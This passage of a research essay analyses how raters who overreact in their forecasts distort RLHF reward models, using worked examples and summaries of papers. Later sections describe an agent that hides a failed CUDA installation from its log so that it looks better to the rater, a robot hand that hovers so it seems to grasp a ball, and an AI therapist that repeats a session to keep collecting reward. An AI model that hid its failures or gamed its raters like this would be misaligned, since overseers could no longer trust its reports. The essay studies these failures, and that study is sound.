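The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent that acted randomly 10% of the time, for which a rater who assumed the agent was perfect did better than one with the correct belief. The loss also doesn't grow steadily with the error. For the perfect agent, assuming a random-action rate of 0.5 did less harm than assuming 0.3. The table supports the claim that wrong beliefs can damage training, but it doesn't give a rule for how much.

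For the human study, the researchers recruited 259 people and randomly divided them into three groups. One group first watched a simulated self-driving car obey the traffic rules and overtake safely. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and left less room for error.

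People who had seen the crashes had a stronger preference for the cautious clips than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crashes would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the other person would. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. To check that the videos had changed participants' beliefs about the car, the team asked them which skills it still needed to learn and had GPT-4 score the replies for safety. Replies from people who had seen the crashes scored lower.

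This is weaker evidence than the trial with the elf. Only 146 people passed the quality checks, and the researchers randomly dropped eight of them to make the groups equal. To remove careless answers, they also kept only those that participants reported with extremely high confidence. But a video of crashes could itself change how confident people feel, which would make the remaining answers harder to compare. Still, both experiments support the same conclusion, and they cover beliefs about the surroundings as well as the system.

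A project can run a similar check on its own raters. For the study advice, the organisers could tell a random half of the raters, truthfully, that most of the gain from cramming fades within a week, and tell the other half nothing. If the informed raters choose the cramming advice less often than the others, beliefs about persistence affect the ratings. If both halves choose it equally often, the raters may already have known the fact, or they may not be thinking about next week's score. Asking both halves to forecast the score would help distinguish these explanations.

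### A protocol for measuring the bias

Once it is clear that beliefs affect the ratings, the next step is to compare those beliefs with actual outcomes. The following procedure adapts the forecasting studies to raters. A small pilot is sensible before using it on a whole pool of raters.

1. Choose items with a known outcome, or one that will arrive soon. For study advice, these could be past students who followed each kind of advice and took a test every week. Choose them before looking at the outcomes, and include effects that last as well as effects that fade.
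2. Estimate the true persistence for each kind of item, by regressing next week's deviation from average on this week's.
3. Ask raters to forecast next week's score. Then show them a piece of news, such as this week's score, and ask for the same forecast again.
4. Collect ordinary ratings of the same items. Have some raters give only ratings, because being asked for a forecast may change how people rate.
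5. Repeat some of the questions later, without warning, to see how much the answers vary by chance.
6. Compute implied persistence by regressing the second forecast on this week's deviation. Compute b by regressing the forecast error on the revision, as Bordalo and colleagues did for professional forecasters.

If implied persistence is higher than true persistence, the raters overreact. This comparison is the easier one to interpret, but as Afrouzi and colleagues point out, it only works if the forecasters have no information except past values and the series fades at a constant rate. Real raters may also know that the student is diligent or that the test will be hard. The error-revision coefficient b is useful then because the revision includes whatever the rater took from the news, even if nobody recorded it.

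The original forecasting experiment is a rough guide to the sample needed. It had about 30 people making 40 forecasts each at every level of persistence. Few rating projects have 40 suitable items per person, so most would need more people.

### Implied persistence and b for the study advice

In the invented example, cramming (advice A) raises this week's score by 12 points and daily practice (advice B) by 6. True persistence is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. Suppose the rater's implied persistence, written q, follows the rule

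q = 0.4 + 0.6ρ

This gives 0.52 for A and 0.88 for B. The assumed rule is fairly mild, since participants in the forecasting experiment overreacted more than this when true persistence was 0.2. The rater expects A to be worth 0.52 × 12 = 6.24 points next week and B to be worth 0.88 × 6 = 5.28 points. The true values are 2.4 and 4.8, so she now ranks them in the wrong order.

To find b, picture many students on the same advice whose scores rise and fall from week to week. Write x₀ for last week's deviation from average, x₁ for this week's and x₂ for next week's. Each is ρ times the one before, plus a random shock. The rater forecasts x₂ twice, and she applies her own persistence q once for every week that she looks ahead:

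first forecast = q²x₀

second forecast = qx₁

The revision is the second forecast minus the first, and the error is the outcome minus the second forecast:

revision = qx₁ − q²x₀ = q(x₁ − qx₀)

error = x₂ − qx₁ = (ρ − q)x₁ + next week's shock

A regression slope is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the right-hand variable, which here is the revision. Let V be the variance of the weekly deviations. The deviations in two neighbouring weeks then have covariance ρV. Next week's shock drops out of the covariance because it comes after both forecasts and is uncorrelated with them.

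covariance = q(ρ − q)(1 − qρ)V

variance of the revision = q²(1 + q² − 2qρ)V

Dividing the first by the second gives

b = (ρ − q)(1 − qρ) / (q(1 + q² − 2qρ))

If the rater judges the persistence correctly, q equals ρ and b is zero. If q is too high, the first bracket is negative and the other terms are positive, so b is negative. For advice A the formula gives (−0.32 × 0.896) / (0.52 × 1.0624), and for advice B it gives (−0.08 × 0.296) / (0.88 × 0.3664).

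| | True persistence (ρ) | Implied persistence (q) | Forecast gain | True gain | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice A | 0.2 | 0.52 | 6.24 | 2.4 | −0.52 |
| Advice B | 0.8 | 0.88 | 5.28 | 4.8 | −0.07 |

When news leads the rater to raise her forecast by 10 points, the new forecast is on average about 5 points too high for a crammer and less than one point too high for a student who practises daily.

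### Why b can mislead

A more negative b doesn't always mean more overreaction. Suppose another rater believes that all of the gain from cramming lasts, so q = 1. She is much further from the truth than the rater in the example, but her b is only −0.40, because b depends on the first forecast as well as the second, and she overreacted in both. Afrouzi and colleagues warn about this dependence on past forecasts.

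If the organisers control the order of events, they can fix this by asking for the first forecast before the rater has seen any of the student's results, so that this forecast is just the average. The revision is then qx₁, and the formula simplifies to b = ρ/q − 1, which is −0.62 for A and −0.09 for B. In this design, 1/(1 + b) equals q/ρ, the ratio of the rater's response to the correct one. The rater responds 2.6 times as strongly as she should to the gain from cramming, and 1.1 times as strongly as she should to the gain from daily practice.

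The longer formula also assumes that the rater uses the same q at every horizon, which doesn't fit the long-range forecasts in the experiment. The rule q = 0.4 + 0.6ρ matches the costly-recall model of Afrouzi and colleagues with a weight of 0.4 on the latest value. In that model, the rater's response two weeks ahead would be 0.42 for cramming, compared with 0.27 under the simple rule. Using 0.42 changes b for advice A from −0.52 to −0.38, even though her one-week forecasts are the same. For advice B, b stays at −0.07. I would use any single value of b only for the direction of the error, and implied persistence for its size.

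Tiny revisions cause a different problem. When an effect fades quickly, a rater who understands this will hardly revise her forecast, and a regression can't measure a slope well if the right-hand variable barely varies. Afrouzi and colleagues simulated forecasters with diagnostic expectations and found that the confidence intervals for b became very wide when persistence was below 0.5, which is where overreaction is likely to be worst. The value of b can also be misleading when an effect doesn't last at all. If the rater's implied persistence is 0.01, her forecasts are nearly perfect, but b is close to −1. Implied persistence avoids both problems because this week's score varies whether or not the rater responds to it.

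Careless forecasts can also make b negative without any overreaction. Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, work out the size of this effect for forecasters who would otherwise have a b of zero:

b = −(noise variance) × (1 − φ) / (variance of revisions)

Here φ is the correlation between the noise in one forecast and the noise in the next. They applied the formula to American inflation forecasts, where the individual coefficients lay between −0.32 and −0.36. If φ is zero, measurement error alone would produce those values only if its standard deviation were 0.82 to 0.94 percentage points. Their separate estimate of the noise in the forecasts was 0.72 to 0.99 points. They still consider the negative coefficients reasonably robust, because measurement error is probably only one of several causes of the noise. That seems fair, but the two ranges are close,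 and these were professionals forecasting a familiar number. Raters who spend a few seconds on each item could easily be noisier.

If the two forecasts are equally noisy, the noise also adds to the variance of the revisions, and noise alone can't push b below −0.5. The −0.52 for cramming is only just beyond that limit. The −0.07 for daily practice is well within it, and noise with 7% of the revisions' variance would be enough to explain it.

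If the protocol's repeated questions ask raters for the second forecast twice, some time apart, the analyst can compute the error from one answer and the revision from the other. Noise in one answer then no longer affects both sides of the regression, provided raters have forgotten their first answer when they are asked again. The noise left in the revision pulls b towards zero, so a clearly negative b becomes more convincing. Noise matters less for implied persistence, since the forecast appears on only one side of that regression.

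Ratings probably contain a lot of noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, looked at pairs of very similar prompts in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of language models. In about 20% of the pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points, and the average gap in those pairs was 34 points. They recommend repeating items in a later session, rewording them and changing the order of the answers. These checks can't detect a shared bias, because a rater who always expects cramming to last will give the same wrong answer every time.

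A single slope can also hide two opposite errors. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022) reports that forecasters of company revenue underreacted to news when their revisions were small or moderate and overreacted when the news was extreme. A straight line fitted to both groups could have a slope near zero, so it helps to plot the errors against the revisions before fitting anything.

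*Measuring Under- and Overreaction in Expectation Formation* (Kučinskas and Peters, 2024) traces how forecast errors respond to a particular shock over time, instead of estimating a single slope. This gives separate estimates for different shocks and horizons. In inflation forecasts, the paper finds underreaction to shocks that affect the whole economy. The method could suit a rating project, where the organisers choose the news and can measure raters' reactions to striking and dull test scores separately. It would need outcomes at several dates, which most projects don't have.

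### From a number to a rating of text

Even a careful measurement of forecasts doesn't show how large the error in ratings is, because raters of AI output seldom give numerical forecasts. They choose between two answers or score an answer for helpfulness. The experiments with the elf and the car show that beliefs affect such judgments, but they don't show that a rater whose numerical forecasts are 2.6 times too responsive will make the same error in her ratings.

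Fan and colleagues found that people reacted differently to new information when judging a state than when forecasting an outcome, which gives a specific reason for doubt. Their participants judged how likely an imaginary company was to be a good one, and also forecast its share-price growth. A good company's share price grew by 100 a month on average, and a bad company's by 0. If a company has a 70% chance of being good, the correct forecast of next month's growth is 70, so both questions have the same numerical answer. Yet 61% of the probability answers underreacted to the latest growth figure and 24% overreacted, while 40% of the growth forecasts underreacted and 54% overreacted.

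Two shortcuts were behind the difference. In 12% of the forecasts, people repeated the latest growth figure. In another 20%, they answered 100 after good news or 0 after bad news, as if they were certain which kind of company it was. Both shortcuts were rare when people gave a probability. Fan and colleagues argue that people use a number that looks like the answer they have to give. When the researchers made the numbers look more alike, the shortcuts became more common for probabilities.

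A rater who has to forecast a test score may copy the 12-point gain in front of her. If she only has to choose the better advice, she doesn't give a number and may not make that mistake. She could make a different one, such as choosing whichever answer mentions the bigger gain. Fan and colleagues found signs of the same shortcuts outside the laboratory, in surveys of professional forecasters and households, but those people were also forecasting numbers.

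No published study seems to have measured overreaction in people's numerical forecasts and then checked whether the same people's ratings of text contain it. A project that follows the protocol could do this with the data it already has. The useful items are pairs in which a rater's own forecasts favour one answer and the real outcomes favour the other, as with the two pieces of study advice. If her ratings on those pairs mostly match her forecasts, the bias has probably reached the ratings. If they match the outcomes, she is using knowledge that her forecasts left out. They may also match neither, perhaps because she prefers the longer or friendlier answer, in which case correcting her forecasts would do little to improve the labels.

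## How overreaction distorts the learned reward

Even if these checks show that a project's raters overreact and that their ratings follow their forecasts, the learned reward may still be usable. If the raters exaggerate every option to the same degree, the better option still looks better. If they exaggerate some options much more than others, the reward model can learn to rank the options in the wrong order, and collecting more labels will reinforce the error.

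### When the order survives

In the study-advice example, cramming (advice A) is worth 2.4 points next week and daily practice (advice B) is worth 4.8. A rater who inflates both gains by half expects 3.6 points from A and 7.2 from B, so she still prefers B. The gap between the gains she expects is 3.6 points instead of 2.4, so with β = 1 she chooses B with a probability of about 0.97, compared with 0.92 for a rater who forecasts correctly.

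If the rater multiplies every gain by the same factor k, the Boltzmann-rational formula becomes

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βk(r_B − r_A)))

The formula contains k and β only as a product, so this rater chooses like a correct forecaster whose rationality parameter is βk. An algorithm that fixes β at 1 will learn a gap of 3.6 instead of 2.4, but it will still rank the advice correctly. A rater who expects three points too many from every piece of advice makes the same choices as a correct forecaster, because choices depend only on the gaps between predictions.

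Diagnostic expectations, in which people exaggerate the latest change in the correct forecast, would produce this harmless pattern. Before the student tried the advice, the correct forecast for next week was the average, so the whole gain is a change in the forecast. With θ = 0.5, about the average that Bordalo and colleagues estimated from surveys, the rater overstates each gain by half and predicts 3.6 and 7.2.

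Uniform overreaction can still make raters choose the wrong option, because they usually forecast only part of the reward, such as when they weigh drawbacks they can see against benefits they have to predict. Suppose daily practice also takes extra effort, which the rater can see and subtracts 3 points for. Its true value falls to 1.8, so cramming, at 2.4, is now the better advice. A rater who inflates both forecasts by half values daily practice at 7.2 − 3 = 4.2 and cramming at 3.6, and so picks daily practice.

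### When short-lived gains come out on top

The experiments don't support a uniform factor. The participants studied by Afrouzi and colleagues overreacted much more when persistence was low than when it was high. They responded even when it was zero, which a uniform factor can't explain because any multiple of zero is zero. Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2026) also found overreaction in a series without persistence, even though they had told participants exactly how the process worked.

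The rule assumed for the rater in the example, q = 0.4 + 0.6ρ, has this uneven shape. She expects 6.24 points from cramming and 5.28 from daily practice, so she favours the worse advice by 0.96 points. With β = 1, she picks cramming about 72% of the time, compared with about 8% for a correct forecaster.

Under this rule, the rater counts all of the gain that will last and 40% of the gain that will fade. Cramming raises this week's score by 12 points, of which 9.6 will fade, so she overrates it by 3.84. Daily practice raises the score by 6 points, of which only 1.2 will fade, so she overrates it by 0.48. The errors differ by 3.36 points, which is more than daily practice's true lead of 2.4, so she rates cramming higher.

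The rater gets the order wrong only if cramming raises this week's score by between about 1.7 and 4 times as much as daily practice does. Below that range she would still prefer daily practice, and above it cramming really would be better. In the example, cramming's gain is twice as large. The implied persistence that Afrouzi and colleagues measured (0.62 and 0.91) would widen the range slightly, to about 1.5 to 4, and the rater would then pick cramming about 88% of the time.

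A reward model fitted to the rater's choices will learn that cramming is worth 0.96 more than daily practice, when daily practice is actually worth 2.4 more than cramming. Increasing the number of labels from 100 to 10,000 narrows the 95% margin of error from about 0.44 to about 0.04, but the estimate still converges to the wrong value.

Majority voting doesn't correct the bias either. If five raters share the bias and choose independently, the majority picks cramming about 87% of the time. With 25 raters, it does so about 99% of the time.

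*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) similarly uses one mathematical term for the error from limited data and another for the error from wrong beliefs about the current state. Those beliefs are the learning system's, not the rater's, but the study-advice example has the same two sources of error, and collecting more labels reduces only the error from limited data.

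Some experimental evidence supports the idea that RLHF adopts the preferences of a biased majority. Horter and colleagues built datasets in which the biased answer won three out of four comparisons, close to the 72% in the example. They describe ordinary RLHF on such data as collapsing towards the biased preferences. They assigned the labels themselves, so the result shows how a biased majority affects training, not how often real raters form one.

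### Why the noise term can't absorb the bias

Lowering β can't correct this mistake, because it only moves the predicted choices closer to 50–50, and the rater picks the worse advice most of the time.

Dividing the gap the rater believes in by the true gap gives the factor β would have to account for. The table shows this ratio for three pairs of study plans, along with the gain each plan produces this week. A positive gap favours the first plan.

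| Pair | True gap | Believed gap | β needed to explain her choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramming (12 points) and lighter cramming (6 points) | 1.2 | 3.12 | 2.6 |
| Daily practice (12 points) and lighter daily practice (6 points) | 4.8 | 5.28 | 1.1 |
| Cramming (12 points) and daily practice (6 points) | −2.4 | 0.96 | −0.4 |

The rater picks the better plan and looks unusually reliable when both plans have the same persistence, but when persistence differs, she looks as if she prefers the worse plan. No single β fits all three pairs, and no positive β fits the last one. Researchers who tested raters only on pairs of plans with similar persistence would wrongly conclude that the raters were highly reliable.

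Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which mismatches the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates. They imagine an algorithm that observes a person's behaviour in every situation, with unlimited data, and wrongly assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational with a particular β. They then ask whether the learned reward meets either of two standards:

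- **Same order.** The learned reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. The model meets this standard if the only mistake is a wrong value of β, and under no other kind of mismatch.
- **Same best policies.** The learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, though it may rank the others differently. The model meets this standard if the person sometimes takes every action and, in every situation, takes the truly best action most often. If the best action isn't the most frequent one somewhere, the guarantee fails.

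The first result explains why inflating every gain by half is harmless. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong β only multiplies the learned reward by a positive number, which can't change any ranking. They argue that many other models of behaviour should tolerate a similar change of scale. A stricter model, in which people always act optimally, tolerates no mismatch.

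The second standard is less strict. If the student's request is the situation and the possible answers are the actions, ratings pass when raters choose the best answer more often than any other. A rater who counted only 20% of the fading gain would expect 4.32 points from cramming and 5.04 from daily practice, so she would pass. The learned gap would be 0.72 points instead of 2.4, which could still cause trouble if the system had to weigh daily practice against its drawbacks. For this pair, she starts to fail when she counts more than about 29% of the fading gain. The weights that match the forecasting experiment are higher, between 45% and 63%.

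### A learner that assumes the rater knows the facts

So far the reward model has scored the advice itself. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm may instead use its own model of what each piece of advice does to infer what the rater wants from her choices. If it assumes that she knows the same facts, her forecasting error makes it infer the wrong goals.

Let w be the reward that the rater attaches to each point on next week's test. (The costly-recall formula used the same letter for something else.) She wants high scores, so the true value is 1. The algorithm knows that cramming is worth 2.4 points and daily practice 4.8, and it assumes that she knows this too. It sees her pick cramming 72% of the time. The natural logarithm of those odds is 0.96, so with β = 1 the algorithm has to solve

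w(2.4 − 4.8) = 0.96

The solution, w = −0.4, implies that the rater wants lower scores. Under this reward, giving no advice is best (0), cramming is next (−0.96) and daily practice is worst (−1.92). The ordinary reward model overrated cramming but could still have been right about other advice, whereas the new error affects every decision in which test scores matter.

The algorithm gets the sign wrong partly because the example contains so little data. Suppose the rater also compares each piece of advice with no advice, equally often. She strongly prefers either piece of advice to none, and the best-fitting w rises to about 0.44. The algorithm then correctly infers that she likes high scores, though it underestimates how much. It also predicts that she will choose cramming over daily practice only 26% of the time, but she does so 72% of the time. Such a large mismatch is a warning that the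 algorithm may be wrong about what the rater believes.

The same mistake can happen with the robot and the treasure, when a rater approves of a step to the left because she wrongly thinks the robot will reappear on the right. Marklund and Van Roy explain that an algorithm will infer a large reward on the left if it uses the true map to measure how good each step is and assumes that the rater knows the map.

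Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that the standard models can't guarantee the right optimal policies if the algorithm assumes the wrong discount rate or the wrong transition probabilities (the chances of ending up in each state after each action). In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that even a nearly correct assumption doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned reward and the true one.

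They illustrate the problem with a robot on a grid whose opposite edges join. On firm ground, the robot goes where it steers. On slippery ground, a robot that steers right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Here are two rewards that fit their description:

| Move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Either diagonal to the right | 1 | 2 |
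| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Either diagonal to the left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On slippery ground, steering right earns 1 point on average under both rewards, because (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Steering left earns −1 under both, and steering up or down earns 0. Someone who believes the ground is slippery will steer the same way under either reward, so her behaviour can't show which one she has. On firm ground, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

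This is a worst-case result, because a single pair of rewards like these breaks the guarantee even if nearly every other reward causes no trouble. The second reward is also rather strange, and an algorithm biased toward simple rewards might never select it. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some rewards in advance can restore the guarantee, as long as the true reward isn't one of them.

This can help a lot, as in the study-advice example, where the algorithm has only one number, w, to learn and small errors in belief cause moderate errors in w. If the rater counts 10% of the fading gain, w falls from 1 to 0.65. It reaches zero at about 29% and −0.4 at 40%. The theorem is a good reason to check an inferred reward before trusting it, but it doesn't show that small errors in belief usually cause large errors in the reward.

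### When the reward model learns value instead of reward

Even a rater who forecasts perfectly can mislead the standard method. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health but an assistant concludes that she enjoys them, it will keep cooking vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

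Like the health-conscious Alice, a rater who approves of a promising position in a game does so because of what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues assume that the rater judges a clip by its bootstrapped return, which includes the value of the state where the clip ends. The standard method leaves that value out.

When two clips start in the same state and last one step, the starting state contributes equally to both, so the rater's choice depends only on the values of their end states. The algorithm fits rewards to these choices, so it gives the end states rewards that match their values. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of this kind, linking all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

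The proof holds for any values the rater believes, correct or not, so the learned reward includes her believed value and any overreaction in it. Fitting the bootstrapped return instead can separate the reward from her believed value under suitable conditions.

Marklund and colleagues call the mixture of reward and value conflation. Apart from a constant and a change of scale, a conflated reward has the form

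learned reward = (1 − κ) × true reward + κ × value

where κ, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. (They write it as β.) The value of a state is the total reward that an agent acting optimally can expect from there on, measured relative to its long-run average.

### How slight conflation can produce the worst policy

Their main example has three states, called here the start, the halfway point and the goal. Each step at the start earns 0, each step at the halfway point earns −1, and each visit to the goal earns a large reward M. An agent at the start that tries to move to the halfway point succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. Once there, it can stay or go on to the goal. It always returns to the start from the goal.

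Marklund and colleagues use M = 20 and ε = 1/15 in their illustrations. With these values, a round trip takes 17 steps on average, with 15 at the start and one at each of the other states, and earns a total reward of 20 − 1 = 19. The best possible average reward is 19/17, or about 1.12 per step, from making round trips, and the worst is −1 per step, from staying at the halfway point forever.

The halfway point nevertheless has a high value, because the goal is only one step away. If the start has a value of 0, the halfway point has a value of 16.76 and the goal 18.88. Mixing these values with the true rewards gives the following learned rewards:

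| Degree of conflation (κ) | Learned reward for each step halfway | Learned reward at the goal | Average learned reward from round trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 19.89 | 1.22 |
| 0.2 | 2.55 | 19.78 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 16.76 | 18.88 | 2.10 |

An agent that stays halfway collects the reward in the second column at every step, whereas one that makes round trips reaches the goal only once in 17 steps. Round trips still earn more at κ = 0.1, but staying earns more at κ = 0.2, and the switch comes at about 0.13. The goal has the highest learned reward in every row, so a developer who only checked that it had a higher reward than the halfway point would miss the problem.

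Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, leads to the worst policy in this example if M is large enough and ε is small enough. For κ = 0.05, their proof covers every M above 3,600 with every ε below 1/60. If the algorithm learns the value alone, as it does from one-step clips, much smaller rewards lead to the same result. With ε = 1/15, M only has to exceed about 1.08.

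This can happen without overreaction, but overreaction can change which behavior scores highest. At κ = 0.1, round trips still score higher than staying at the halfway point if the rater's values are correct, but not if she overestimates the value of the halfway point by about 28%. That could happen if seeing an agent nearly at the goal makes her too optimistic.

### Where to expect this problem

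Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise when highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and states with high value but little reward of their own are easy to revisit. They proved the worst-policy results only for the three-state example, and they say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real learned rewards. They also cite a result by Knox and colleagues that the optimal policies don't change if a reward model learns exactly how much worse each action is than the best one, instead of learning the value of each state. In experiments, however, agents did poorly when the reward model learned this only approximately.

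The problem also depends on adding up the learned reward over many steps. If a chatbot gives one answer and the task ends there, the system can't collect the same expected benefit again by stopping halfway. The value of the answer is then the right thing to maximise, and the only concern is whether the rater forecast it correctly. For example, when the task is to give a single piece of study advice, conflation does no harm, but overreaction can still reverse the ranking of the possible answers.

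Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that treats patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder over many sessions. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist washing his hands for a minute, and then for longer and longer. If developers train a reward model on people's choices between transcripts of such sessions, it will probably reward the one-minute exercise because it is a step towards a cure. But a cured patient stops coming, so the AI earns no more reward from him. It could collect more by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. If raters also expect the relief from one good session to last longer than it does, they will rate the short exercise even more highly.

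## What a system trained on the distorted reward learns to do

The rater in the study-advice example picks cramming over daily practice in about 72% of comparisons, but a system trained on her choices can end up recommending cramming every time. The learned reward is 0.96 points higher for cramming, and a policy that maximises this reward always picks the higher-scoring advice. Students then gain 2.4 points next week instead of the 4.8 they would have gained from daily practice. This is worse than choosing between the two at random, which would have gained them 3.6 points on average.

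### How training magnifies a small lead

Developers usually limit how far training can move a policy from the model they started with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the best policy under such a limit. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the learned reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

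new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(η × learned reward)

The number η is the strength of optimisation, and a looser limit means a larger η. If the starting model gives each piece of study advice half the time, the formula has these effects:

| Strength (η) | Chance of recommending cramming | Average true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.6 |
| 1 | 72% | 3.1 |
| 3 | 95% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.4 |

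At η = 1, the policy recommends cramming as often as the rater chose it, and stronger optimisation exaggerates her preference. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) also treats RLHF as this kind of exponential reweighting and argues that it can amplify errors in the learned reward.

Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the starting model's answers with that behaviour have a higher average value of exp(η × learned reward) than its other answers. The size of the change also depends on how common the behaviour already is. If the starting model almost never recommends cramming, training has little to amplify. Under weak optimisation, a behaviour becomes more common if its answers have a higher average reward. Under strong optimisation, the exponential gives the highest-scoring answers far more weight,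 so a few of them can make a behaviour more common even if its average reward is lower.

### Picking the best of many answers

Developers can also use a reward model without further training by having the policy write several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This simple method shows why some rating errors do much more damage than others.

Suppose a system picks the highest-rated of 16 answers, and each rating is the answer's true value plus an independent error. If the true values and errors are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the ratings' standard deviation is √2 times that of the true values. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer's rating is on average 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5, standard deviations of true value above the mean. On average, half of that lead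 comes from rating error, so the real gain is about 1.25.

Selecting answers by their ratings still helps users, but the apparent gain is twice the real one. With 100 answers to choose from, the apparent gain rises to about 3.5 and the real gain to about 1.8.

Overreaction can reverse this. The last row of the table is for the rater who counts all of the gain that will last and 40% of the gain that will fade. It assumes standard deviations across answers of 1 point for the lasting gain and 4 points for the fading gain, a correlation of −0.8 between them, and no other error in the ratings. The correlation is negative because time spent cramming leaves less time for practice, so answers with a large fading gain tend to have a small lasting one.

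| Source of the rating error | Apparent gain, best of 16 | Real gain, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent error with the same spread as true value | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 40% of a fading gain that is unrelated to the lasting gain | 3.33 | 0.94 |
| 40% of a fading gain that comes at the expense of the lasting gain | 1.77 | −0.49 |

In the last case, lasting gain falls by an average of 0.28 points for each extra point of rating, so choosing the best-rated answer does harm. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever higher-rated answers tend to have lower true value.

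Training can do more damage than selection because it changes which answers the policy writes. The policy can't learn to cause a rater's errors if they are pure chance, but an overreacting rater's errors have causes it can reproduce, such as a quick visible gain, a vivid promise or a confident claim that a trend will continue.

The policy can also leave out information that would have corrected the rater's forecast. In the experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues, a line showing the long-run average removed most of the bias. A sentence about how students who cram usually do a week later might have the same effect on a rater. If such sentences lower ratings, training will make them rarer. This prediction comes from the forecasting research, and nobody seems to have tested it on a trained system.

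### Raters who see only part of what happens

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what a policy learns if raters have to guess part of what happened. In their model, the rater sees an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the events behind it. She judges the observation by its believed return:

believed return of o = sum over all possible s of B(s | o) × G(s)

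Here s is a possible course of events, G(s) is its true return, and B(s | o) is the probability the rater assigns to s after seeing o. She chooses between two observations according to the Boltzmann-rational formula, with believed returns in place of true ones.

Standard RLHF does not account for raters judging the return they believe occurred instead of the actual return. Lang and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons, RLHF learns this believed return plus a constant, as long as the same events always produce the same observation. The policy then maximises how good its behaviour looks to the rater.

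They define two kinds of error. Overestimation error is the amount by which the believed return exceeds the true return, and underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Averaged over everything a policy does, these satisfy

believed return − true return = overestimation error − underestimation error

If the policy that looks best differs from the truly best policy in both believed and true return, its believed return is higher and its true return is lower. The left side of the equation is therefore larger for the policy that looks best. The right side must be larger too, so this policy has more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

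Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation, in which the rater overestimates the new policy's return by more than the truly best policy's, and also believes the new policy's return is higher. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. They call the second result overjustification, in which a policy gives up true return so that the rater underestimates it less. Their example is a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work she has done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

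In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. It can run the second installation normally or add a command that hides any error message. Suppose the agent loses 5 points for a visible failure and 6 for a hidden one, because people dislike concealment. A success looks the same either way, so only failures affect the comparison.

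After a hidden failure, the log doesn't mention CUDA. The rater can't tell whether the agent concealed a failure, which is worth −6, or never tried, which is worth 0. If she considers these equally likely, the believed return is −3. Hiding the failure therefore looks 2 points better than showing it, which is worth −5, although hiding it is really 1 point worse. Training favours the honest log only if she is more than 5/6 sure that a log without CUDA hides a failure. In simulations with an artificial rater, the learned policy switched at the predicted threshold.

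In this example, the rater is guessing about the past, but the formula also applies to guesses about the future, because Lang and colleagues allow B to be any belief, including the forecast of a rater who overreacts. In the study-advice example, the rater overestimates the results of cramming far more than those of daily practice, and expects cramming to work better. A policy that always recommends cramming therefore meets both conditions for deceptive inflation, even if every sentence it writes is true.

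This problem arises when the rater's beliefs are systematically wrong for the policy being rated. Limited information alone isn't enough to cause it. Lang and colleagues show that if a rater with limited information knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, the believed and true returns would be equal on average.

A learning algorithm that knows what the rater believes can credit her approval to the events she had in mind. In four simulated cases where the standard method chose the wrong action, this algorithm chose the right one in three, though one of those successes is attributed to luck. Knowing her beliefs isn't always enough, because some outcomes look identical. A successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the algorithm can't learn from her comparisons how much she values each kind of success separately.

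Real people don't assign probabilities to every possible course of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a belief as a list of features and how strongly the rater thinks each is present. They recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters approved when the hand was merely in front of the ball, because on video the hand seemed to be holding it. An algorithm that accounted for this mistaken belief would reward grasping instead of hovering.

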